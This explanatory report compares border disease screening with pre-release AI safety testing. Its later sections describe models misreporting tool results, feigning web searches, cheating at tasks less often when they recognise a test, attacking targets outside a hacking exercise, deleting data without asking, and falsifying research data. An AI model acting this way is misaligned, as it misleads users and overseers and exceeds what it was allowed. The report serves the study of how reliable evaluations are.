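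*Fever screening during the influenza (H1N1-2009) pandemic at Narita International Airport, Japan* (Nishiura and Kamiya, 2011) sets out the same rule for influenza. The sensitivity of fever screening is the share of infected people who have a fever, multiplied by the share of fevers that the scanner detects. For a pre-release test of an AI model, the first number would be the share of dangerous properties that show at all during testing. Better tools and more skilled testers might raise the second number, but the test's sensitivity could never exceed the first.

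### Scanner accuracy and false alarms

The 86% figure reflects the researchers' choice of alarm setting more than how good thermal scanners are. In *Thermal Image Scanning for Influenza Border Screening* (2011), Priest, Duncan and colleagues scanned 1,275 travellers arriving in Christchurch, New Zealand, and then took their temperatures with an ear thermometer. Only seven had a fever of 37.8°C or more. The researchers chose the alarm setting that brought sensitivity closest to 85%, which detected six of the seven.

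At that setting, the scanner also flagged 29% of all travellers in the study. Fever was so rare among ordinary arrivals that only about 1.5% of alarms would have been correct. If five of 1,000 passengers had a fever, the scanner would flag four of them, along with nearly 290 people without one. A higher alarm temperature would reduce false alarms but miss more fevers.

Priest and colleagues also tested the travellers for influenza, whether or not they had a fever. Thirty were infected, but none had a temperature of 37.8°C or higher, so even a perfectly accurate fever scanner set to that threshold would have missed them all. However, most had influenza B, which causes fever less often than influenza A, and the flights lasted only three to four hours.

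Estimates of scanner accuracy vary widely. Gostic and colleagues took their 70% from a review of earlier studies, most of which found between 60% and 88%, though a few found as little as 4%. At Narita, Nishiura and Kamiya measured between 51% and 70%, depending on the temperature that counted as a fever. Their test conditions were stricter than most, with passengers walking past at distances of up to 19 metres. But the scanners had already flagged most of the people in their sample, so the figures may not apply to passengers in general.

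Using 70% instead of 86% changes the results less than might be expected. *Effectiveness of interventions targeting air travellers for delaying local outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2* reports that this shortens the delay to an outbreak by about 20%.

### Hidden symptoms and untruthful answers

Some infected travellers pass the check because medicine has hidden their symptoms. Of nine passengers with pandemic influenza whom Nishiura and Kamiya studied at Narita, five had taken cold or cough remedies that lower a fever, and only two of the nine had a temperature of 38°C or more when they arrived. Nine people are too few for a reliable percentage, and all of them were cases that the airport had found. People who take a cold remedy before a long flight are not necessarily trying to deceive anyone, but Gostic and colleagues mention news reports from early 2020 of travellers who took medicine to get past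 the fever check. Their main results assume that nobody does this, so the real detection rate may be lower.

The evidence on honesty is weaker still. The 25% figure comes from screening for pandemic influenza in Auckland and Sydney in 2009. In Auckland, screening found 4 of an estimated 69 infected arrivals. Nobody asked the missed travellers whether they knew they had been near a case. Gostic and colleagues assumed in 2015 that at least a quarter of the 69, or about 17 people, knew. If only the four reported it, 23% of those who knew were honest. The same calculation for Sydney gave 27%. Both are upper estimates, because if more people knew, a smaller share of them told the truth.

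### How well do the models fit?

The 2015 model's predictions matched one real screening programme but not another. It predicted that screening in Sydney would find 32% of arrivals infected with influenza, but the actual figure was 7%. For Auckland it predicted 6%, which was correct. That match is weak evidence for the model, because Auckland relied on questionnaires and its results had helped to set the model's figure for how honestly travellers answer them.

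For Ebola, the model predicted about a 50% chance of detection, and Gostic and colleagues counted three imported cases, all missed. One of them probably should not count. According to *The risk of global Ebola virus spread is low*, the United States introduced its enhanced airport screening because of that case, a traveller from Liberia who was the first undiagnosed case to reach the country. If the chance of detection were 50%, entry screening would miss both of the other two one time in four, so two misses are hardly enough to show whether the prediction was wrong.

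Early Covid-19 figures suggest that entry screening caught a smaller share of infected travellers than the models predicted. In Quilty and colleagues' simulation, entry screening finds nine of the 55 infected people who get past the exit check, or 16%. *Detection of imported COVID-19 cases worldwide* (Mouchtouri, Bogogiannidou and colleagues, 2020) covers countries that screened arrivals between 24 January and 17 February 2020. Airport checks there caught 14 of 271 cases, or 5.2%, while hospitals and clinics found 210. The 271 cases include some people who caught the virus from an imported case, which makes the percentage slightly too low, but they omit infected travellers who were never found, which makes it too high, perhaps by much more.

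*Estimating the number of undetected COVID-19 cases among travellers from mainland China* estimated that 70% to 75% of cases exported from Wuhan went undetected in every country. Gostic and colleagues cited similar estimates as consistent with their own results. The comparison is loose because those estimates cover cases that airports, hospitals and contact tracing all missed.

The models are more accurate about why screening misses infected travellers, which is that many have no symptoms when they travel. Gostic and colleagues found 104 imported Covid-19 cases with known dates for both travel and first symptoms. Symptoms began after the day of travel in 75 of them (72%) and on the day itself in another 15 (14%). A study in Kakulu and colleagues' review found that 19.6% of 1,610 people who brought the virus into China had symptoms on the day they entered.

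The best count of the two kinds of miss comes from China's screening for pandemic influenza in 2009. Yu and colleagues had records of 932 cases linked to international travel. In 468 of them, the person fell ill at least a day after arriving. Border staff caught 74% of the other 464, a far higher share than most programmes managed, and missed about 120. So roughly four in five of the missed travellers were not yet ill when they crossed the border. The true share of undetectable cases was probably higher, because these records leave out infections too mild for anyone to report.

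### Would a laboratory test find the rest?

PCR tests, which look for a virus's genetic material, can detect many infected people whom a temperature check would miss because they have no symptoms. But a PCR test cannot detect the virus until there is enough of it in the sample, so someone who caught it the day before will usually test negative.

Bubar, Middleton and colleagues (2025), in *A fundamental limit to the effectiveness of traveller screening with molecular tests*, modelled how much difference this makes. They assumed a single PCR test at departure, with instant results, full compliance and no errors once the virus reached a detectable level. In a growing epidemic, this test would find 70.9% of travellers infected with influenza A, 47.8% of those with Covid-19, 10.5% of those with Ebola and 3.1% of those with SARS. The Covid-19 figure is close to an estimate of 52% from actual testing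 at US airports in 2022.

The figure for SARS is very low because patients usually feel ill before the test can detect the virus. In the first days of symptoms, between 50% and 80% of nose and throat samples tested negative. A temperature check could have flagged some of the people who tested negative.

The share of infected travellers found also overstates how useful the test is. With Covid-19, many of the people who test positive are near the end of their infection and will pass the virus to few others, while those who caught it too recently to test positive have their whole infectious period ahead of them. In the model, each missed traveller infected an average of 2.5 people after the journey, while each detected traveller would have infected 1.8. The test found 48% of infected travellers, but those travellers would have caused only 40% of the subsequent infections.

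## What makes a border check catch more?

During the Covid-19 pandemic, countries improved on the symptom check mainly by giving travellers a laboratory test and making them wait before letting them go. A single test usually found about half to two thirds of infected travellers. In models, a week's quarantine with a test near the end stopped nearly all of them, provided that people stayed in quarantine.

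### A single laboratory test

A PCR test's chance of detecting an infection depends on how many days have passed since exposure. Kucirka, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in False-Negative Rate*, pooled seven studies to estimate how often the test misses an infected person. Their estimate was 100% on the first day after exposure, 67% on day 4, 38% on the day symptoms began (typically day 5) and 20%, the lowest, on day 8. By day 21 it had risen back to 66%.

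*Estimating the effectiveness of routine asymptomatic PCR testing at different frequencies* (Hellewell, Russell and colleagues, 2021) found that the test detected infections sooner. It used results from 27 London health workers who took swabs about twice a week, whether or not they felt ill. The chance of detection peaked at 77% on day 4 and fell to 50% by day 10. The first estimate for day 4 was much lower, at 33%, but it is so uncertain that the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 73%.

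Both groups had to work with uncertain dates of infection. In *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults*, Killingley, Mann and Kalinova (2022) knew the exact date because they put the virus into the noses of 36 healthy volunteers, 18 of whom became infected. The virus typically became measurable in throat swabs after about 40 hours and peaked at around five days, which fits the faster rise better.

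Many countries asked for a negative result before departure, which keeps some infected people off the plane. A test after arrival does more to protect the destination. *Reducing travel-related SARS-CoV-2 transmission with layered mitigation measures* (Johansson, Wolford and colleagues, 2021) modelled travellers who caught the virus in the week before landing. A test three days before arrival prevented 5% to 13% of the infections they would otherwise have caused at the destination. A test one day before arrival prevented 17% to 35%, and a test a day or two after arrival prevented 29% to 53%. The earliest test prevents the fewest infections because it misses everyone who catches the virus after taking it, and those travellers have their whole infectious period ahead of them.

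A test's timing can matter more than its accuracy. Johansson and colleagues also looked at infections passed on during the journey. A test with a peak sensitivity of 80% prevented 47% to 58% of these when taken the day before departure, while one with a peak sensitivity of 95% prevented only 18% to 35% when taken three days before.

*Pre-departure PCR testing of travellers for SARS-CoV-2 was an effective tool* (Møller, Moestrup and colleagues, 2025) compared 26,406 pre-departure tests on people travelling from Denmark to Greenland with the positive tests the same people had in Greenland over the next two weeks. The pre-departure tests found 166 infected people, about 60% of those who tested positive either before departure or in Greenland. In January 2022, the last month of the programme, the share was only 36%.

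By then the virus was spreading inside Greenland, so some of the travellers whom the first test seemed to miss had probably caught it after landing. Greenland had also stopped requiring a test after arrival, so other travellers whom the first test missed may never have been counted. The first error inflates the count of missed infections and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which is larger.

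A test on arrival in Munich may have found less than half. *SARS-CoV-2 Prevalence on and Incidence after Arrival in Travelers on Direct Flights* covers 2,728 people who flew in from Cape Town in late 2021, just after the Omicron variant appeared. The airport test found 90 confirmed cases. Of 490 people who tested negative and later answered a questionnaire, 21 (4.3%) said they had tested positive within two weeks. If that rate held for everyone who tested negative, the airport test found this share of the cases:

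90 / (90 + 0.043 × 2,638) ≈ 44%

Only 19% of those tested filled in the questionnaire, and people who had fallen ill may have been more likely to reply, which would make the test look worse than it was.

The widest survey of the evidence is *International travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of 62 studies up to November 2020 published by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. In five studies of real travellers, laboratory tests found 58% to 90% of cases. Symptom and exposure checks found less than 54% in eight of the nine studies that looked at them. The reviewers had low or very low confidence in these numbers, partly because most of the travellers had been on evacuation flights or cruise ships.

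### Why waiting helps

A test can't detect the virus in someone who caught it yesterday, but it probably will in five days. Quarantine keeps that person away from others in the meantime. *A year of Covid-19* describes how Iceland moved to this approach in 2020. From June, travellers could take one test at the border instead of quarantining for 14 days, but from 19 August they needed two tests, five days apart.

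In *What effect might border screening have on preventing importation of COVID-19*, Bays, Bennett and Finnie (2022) added a period of isolation to their earlier model. The table shows what share of the infected travellers missed by a departure check were found at the end of isolation.

| Wait before the test | Covid-19 | Influenza | SARS | Ebola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 35% | 10% | 3% |
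| 2 days | 41% | 97% | 44% | 15% |
| 8 days | 94% | 100% | 98% | 62% |

Every row models the same test, which detects everyone who has passed the incubation period and nobody who hasn't, so the figures are upper limits. No single length of quarantine suits every disease. Two days is enough to catch nearly all influenza cases, while eight days still misses more than a third of Ebola cases.

Waiting also reduces risk without detecting anyone, because some people stop being infectious before the wait ends. *Strategies to reduce the risk of SARS-CoV-2 importation from international travellers* (Clifford, Quilty and colleagues, 2021) included this effect in a model of flights to the United Kingdom. It compared each measure with a baseline in which 70% of people with symptoms didn't fly and there were no other measures.

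| Measure | Reduction in infectious travellers entering the community |
|---|---|
| Test within a day before the flight | 31% |
| Test on arrival, release the next day | 45% |
| 7 days' quarantine, no test | 83% |
| 5 days' quarantine, then a test | 89% |
| 7 days' quarantine, then a test | 94% |
| 14 days' quarantine, no test | 98% |

Fourteen days of quarantine worked almost as well for people who never had symptoms, with a reduction of 96%. Nobody had identified them as infected, but nearly all had recovered by the time they left quarantine. Adding a test allowed a much shorter stay with slightly less protection, and a second test made little further difference.

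Repeated tests on real travellers gave similar results. Kakulu and colleagues include a study of arrivals in Canada in which 248 people tested positive, 167 of them (67%) at the airport. A second test on day 7 found another 67, and a third on day 14 found the last 14. Some participants skipped the later tests, which probably hid some cases, and adjusting for these lowers the airport test's share to about 57%. Only three of the 167 reported any symptoms on arrival. The study excluded visibly ill passengers, so a symptom check on all arrivals would have found more than three infected people, but it would still have missed the other 164.

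Repeated tests also catch more infections early when the results come back quickly. Hellewell and colleagues estimated that testing every two days would catch 58% of infections before symptoms began if results took one day, but only 42% if they took two.

Studies of real travellers support combining quarantine with tests less strongly than the models do. In the four such studies in the Cochrane review, the combination found about 69% to 90% of cases, hardly more than tests alone. The studies covered different kinds of traveller and counted cases differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much quarantine adds. The reviewers concluded that a long enough quarantine would probably prevent most onward infection if people complied, but warned that the true effects of most travel measures were likely to differ substantially from the published estimates.

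### When travellers don't stay in quarantine

Compliance can matter more than the length of quarantine. In the model by Johansson and colleagues, a 14-day quarantine that everyone obeyed prevented 96% to 100% of onward infections. When poor compliance made quarantine only half as effective, and people also isolated if they developed symptoms, 14 days prevented 71% to 77% and seven days prevented 70% to 72%. Adding a test in the first three days after arrival helped more than adding a second week, raising the seven-day figure to between 77% and 86%.

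In the summer of 2020, England relied on returning travellers to quarantine themselves. *Genomic assessment of quarantine measures to prevent SARS-CoV-2 importation and transmission* used the genomes of virus samples to trace later cases back to these travellers. Fewer cases were linked to travellers from countries covered by the quarantine rule, but mainly because the rule discouraged people from visiting those countries.

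New Zealand relied much less on travellers themselves. From 9 April 2020, it put all returning residents in hotels for 14 days of managed isolation, and by the middle of that year it was testing them on days 3 and 12. *Going hard and early* reports that the country's only cases between mid-May and 11 August were among people in these hotels. *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals* used a model to estimate that each infected arrival had a less than 1% chance of still being infectious on release, provided that guests did not infect one another.

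The virus still escaped several times. *Real-Time Genomics for Tracking Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Border Incursions* lists 13 community outbreaks up to the end of April 2021, with 225 cases and three deaths. *Vaccination and testing of the border workforce for COVID-19* covers 14 breaches between July 2020 and March 2021. Six began with a quarantine worker who caught the virus and three with spread between guests. The other five began with workers elsewhere at the border, such as aircrew, or had no known cause. None of the known causes was a traveller who arrived with an infection that outlasted the two weeks of quarantine.

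Spread inside the hotels is a particular problem because a guest who catches the virus on day 12 leaves while still early in the incubation period. *Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 during Border Quarantine* describes a person who fell ill in the community after 14 days of isolation and two negative tests. Investigators linked the case to a chain of infections that probably included one airborne infection without direct contact.

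### The cost of making everyone wait

A quarantine for all arrivals mostly confines uninfected people. In the Canadian study, about 1.5% of participants tested positive. At that rate, quarantining 1,000 travellers for 14 days would confine uninfected people for a total of 13,790 days to contain 15 infected ones. An eight-day stay with a test on day 7 would cut this to 7,880 days. Quarantine is also unpleasant. Participants' average well-being score fell from 19.8 to 15.5 out of 25 in their first week.

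Whether it is worthwhile to catch more infected travellers depends on how widespread the disease already is in the country. Clifford and colleagues estimated that, with no quarantine or tests, about six infectious travellers a week would have entered the United Kingdom from the United States in July 2020. Six more cases make little difference where thousands of people are already infected, but any one of them might have started an outbreak in a country that had eliminated the virus, as New Zealand had.

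### Tuberculosis checks before entry

Some infections stay hidden too long for any quarantine to help. Most people who catch tuberculosis have a latent infection at first, in which the bacteria are alive but cause no illness and cannot spread to others. The infection later becomes active in a minority of people, sometimes after many years.

The United Kingdom requires people from countries where tuberculosis is common to be screened for it before they can get a visa for more than six months. Adults have a chest X-ray, and if it suggests tuberculosis, a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from samples of their sputum. Anyone with active disease in the lungs needs treatment before travelling. An airport check could not include the laboratory test, because growing the bacteria can take weeks.

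The UK's pre-entry tuberculosis check finds far more cases per person screened than airport screening for Covid-19 did. In *Prevalence of and risk factors for active tuberculosis in migrants screened before entry to the UK* (2016), Aldridge, Zenner and colleagues reported 92 confirmed cases per 100,000 applicants, or about one in 1,100. The US Covid-19 programme found one case per 85,000 travellers.

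*Tuberculosis in migrants moving from high-incidence to low-incidence countries*, a 2016 study by the same researchers, followed 519,955 migrants who had passed the check. By the end of 2013, 1,873 of them had developed tuberculosis, a rate of 147 cases per 100,000 people per year. Many probably had a latent infection when they applied, which a chest X-ray is not designed to find, though others may have caught the disease later. Reading the X-rays more carefully would have prevented few of these cases. A blood or skin test can detect latent infection, and treatment then makes active disease less likely.

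The X-ray still helped predict who would fall ill. Migrants with a suspicious X-ray but negative sputum tests were about three times as likely to develop tuberculosis as those with a clear X-ray. Health services could use that result to decide whom to follow up after arrival.

### When a border check works

Nishiura and Kamiya's rule for fever screening, the share of infected people with a sign multiplied by the share of signs detected, holds for other checks too. At a real border it needs a third number, the share of infected travellers who go through the check at all. Suppose that 95% of travellers infected with Covid-19 go through the check and that the test picks up 90% of detectable infections. These two figures are invented, but the share with a detectable sign can come from the model by Bays and colleagues:

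On arrival: 0.95 × 0.09 × 0.90 ≈ 8%

After eight days: 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.90 ≈ 80%

A perfect test on arrival would raise the 8% only to about 9%. A country therefore needs to know which of the three numbers is lowest before spending money on the others. A more sensitive test is worth buying when most infected people already show signs, as people with active tuberculosis usually do on an X-ray. If the signs appear within days, a waiting period will catch more infected people.

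Once the wait is long enough and the test is good, most of the remaining risk comes from ways around the check. *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals* found that the best improvement to New Zealand's quarantine hotels would be to keep guests apart, for instance by closing shared smoking and exercise areas.

Even a good check needs follow-up to find the people it missed. Kakulu and colleagues report that airport checks in Taiwan found about a third of 320 imported Covid-19 cases, quarantine found another 27.7%, and contact tracing found 16.2%. Hospitals and clinics reported the remaining 23.4%.

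## How well do pre-release tests predict a model's behaviour in use?

Taiwan could judge its airport checks because other people had counted the cases the checks missed. The equivalent for an AI model is to record before release how often testers expect it to misbehave, then count how often it does once the public is using it. OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in June 2026.

A test can miss a harmful behaviour for four reasons:

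- Nobody tested for it. Testers look for the faults they have thought of, and OpenAI's tests had not covered the flattery that made it withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.
- It is too rare to turn up in the sample, however good the test is.
- The test conditions differ from real use. A model may behave well in a short exchange and badly when a tool fails in the middle of a long task.
- The model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it.

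### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that addresses all four problems to some extent. It works like this:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, after software has removed identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
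3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. Another AI model, the grader, marks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader marks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and made forecasts for three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern the content of replies to users, such as hateful content or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as a false claim to have finished a task.

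Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One is to use difficult prompts, which are real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already relied on these in its release decisions. The other is to assume the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

When the rate of a behaviour changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while predictions from difficult prompts were correct in 7 (54%). These 13 cases cover only the nine kinds of forbidden content for which OpenAI had difficult prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

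Thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where the prompts had produced no violations in any model and so gave no prediction. Nor can anyone know before release which rates will change by that much. With small changes included, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of 27 cases (74%), and the difficult prompts did so in 16 (59%).

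The simulation can also forecast the rate itself. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
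|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating things its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

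The forecast in the top row would have been valuable, because GPT-5.4 misreported its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5% of the true figure. The worst forecast, in the bottom row, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. A developer who relied on it would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it tripled.

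The simulation's predictions were closer than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many respects, which made the assumption of no change hard to improve on. The simulation came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

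The simulation's advantage over difficult prompts is less secure than the 92% suggests. OpenAI filed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. These came closer than difficult prompts for seven of nine kinds of content, but the overall difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The researchers then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the results. They then found two mistakes in their figures for the simpler methods. Correcting these made the simulation look worse, and it led for six of the nine kinds (p = 0.047). The researchers reported all of this and do not treat the last figure as confirmed.

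To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. The users' messages were then of the same kind, so any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation. Differences between the simulation and the real product explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect that the main cause was a difference between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed it.

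Even an accurate forecast would leave the test's sensitivity uncertain. The same grader marks replies before and after release, so if it misses a kind of lie in the simulation, it will probably miss it in real use too. The predicted and observed rates will then agree, but both will be too low. Grading also depends on the model's written reasoning, which could become less revealing in future models.

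The conversations also leave out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, and both the forecast and the later count would then miss them. Nobody has measured how much difference this makes.

### One new behaviour is not a measure of sensitivity

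Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI had a test for it. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated audit detected the behaviour. They conclude that the audit would have caught it before release. They know of no other new form of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations during the period they studied.

The audit caught calculator hacking, but one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any sensitivity. An audit that catches only one new behaviour in twenty would still have a 5% chance of this result, so we can't rule out a sensitivity as low as 5%. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, which made it easier to find than most of the behaviours a developer would worry about.

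OpenAI's count of one new behaviour includes only what came to its attention, and it searches real conversations with the same kind of audit it used before release. A subtle behaviour that the audit missed both times would not be counted. The US Covid-19 programme had a similar gap in its records.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment, and Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000. This assumes that the audit notices every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Calculator hacking is the main evidence that it can notice any new behaviour.

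### What a sample can rule out

Suppose that testers check 100,000 replies and find no failures. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^100,000. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^100,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 100,000

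As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about three divided by the number of trials. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same result the other way round: if the true rate is 3 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day could have 3,000 failures a day, even though the test found none. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches half, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000.

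Rarer failures will usually escape a sample of any practical size. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in a simulation of one million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The imaginary service above would have ten such failures on its first day. Canada's SARS screening was also looking for something very rare, with about one infected traveller per million arrivals.

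OpenAI says the practical limit of its experiments is about one case in 200,000 messages. For anything rarer, it says developers still need attack testing and other work aimed at specific dangers.

Recent work on rare behaviours tries to get past this limit by sampling unevenly. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for that choice. With invented numbers, suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a certain risky situation, and that the model fails in one in 10,000 of those. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would almost certainly contain no failures. A sample of 100,000 from the risky kind alone would contain about ten:

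10 / 100,000 × 1 / 1,000 = 1 / 10,000,000

The testers get a usable estimate of a one-in-10-million failure rate from a sample of 100,000. But they need to know which situations are risky and how common those are, and the method doesn't measure failures in other situations. It also can't account for any new situations that the new model's abilities create, because those are missing from the old conversations.

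Difficult prompts are also an uneven sample, and there is no simple way to correct for this. Williams and colleagues converted the results on these prompts into rates by fitting a separate line for each kind of content, using only three earlier models. That is little data for fitting a line, especially for extremist content, where all three models had scored zero.

### Making the test resemble real use

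Agents are harder to test by replaying past conversations. An agent uses tools to carry out tasks, and may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one job. Testers can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, because it might cause the harm they are testing for.

Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate tool responses in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To test the simulation's realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. A judge that can't tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. At first, the judge picked it 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of earlier tool responses and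 read-only versions of network services.

Outside testers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old data, especially since about two thirds of it consists of chats with no more than two user messages. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, they found errors about 37 times larger than for the rest.

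People's use of a model also changes from week to week. For the typical behaviour in the study, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, which the researchers could not separate out. They suggest using the most recent conversations available.

Testing a model on its own can also give an unrepresentative result. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), points out that people use a complete product, with filters, memory and connected tools, while much research tests only the model inside. The institute recommends giving testers the same access as users and reproducing each tool faithfully. It still considers monitoring after release essential.

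### How often do models recognise a test?

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and, separately, for any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

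| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

On all three measures, the simulation was much closer to real use than the traditional tests were. The model correctly identified traditional tests as tests almost every time, largely from their format, such as exam-style questions. It wrongly classed 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and many of these came from people doing homework or trying out the model.

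The simulation was less convincing with a newer model and simulated tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a simulation of 54,218 Codex tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. The original work used several models, so its figure is not exactly comparable. The judge picked Astra's simulated version over the real one 42.6% of the time, and OpenAI considers this the better measure of realism. A reader's comment on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models often become suspicious when a tool returns an error, which also happens in real use.

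Anthropic's models show the same trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words. Anthropic also found significantly more evaluation awareness in Sonnet 5's written reasoning than in that of earlier models.

Counts of test awareness based on a model's written reasoning are probably too low, because some signs of awareness appear only in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about an earlier model called Mythos Preview, reports that 6.5% of the model's turns showed such signs only internally, while 0.8% showed them only in the text. The news site Transformer pointed out that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier OpenAI models, so its true rate may be higher than the published one.

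### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classed nearly all the ability tests correctly when asked, but the researchers found no mention of an alignment test in its reasoning while it was taking them. A model that does notice may still behave the same way. For example, a maths problem has the same answer even if it is obviously from an exam.

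To show that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026) tried a simple version of this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, giving two Anthropic models a task they could cheat at by taking a shortcut. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

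If Fable 5.2 recognised every test as clearly as it did that one, testers would see about a fifth of its real cheating. But this estimate comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have hinted that conduct mattered, whatever the model believed about being tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. For the Astra system card, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited this. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified the details that showed they were.

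If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the 60 runs are weak evidence about what it would do in the real world. But the institute also notes that other developers' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

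OpenAI tried to account for models recognising that they were being tested in its Codex simulation. Astra had 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, the reduction was 57%. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore does not explain the improvement, although unwritten awareness still could. The counts are also small, and by a rough calculation the true reduction could be from 30% to 70%.

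Neither model had any flags at the highest severity level, which is for actions that form part of a wider harmful plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such flags is about 5.5 in 100,000 tasks for each model.

The independent testing group Apollo Research was more cautious about its own results for Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it was allowed to reason. Apollo also had only three days for the tests. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

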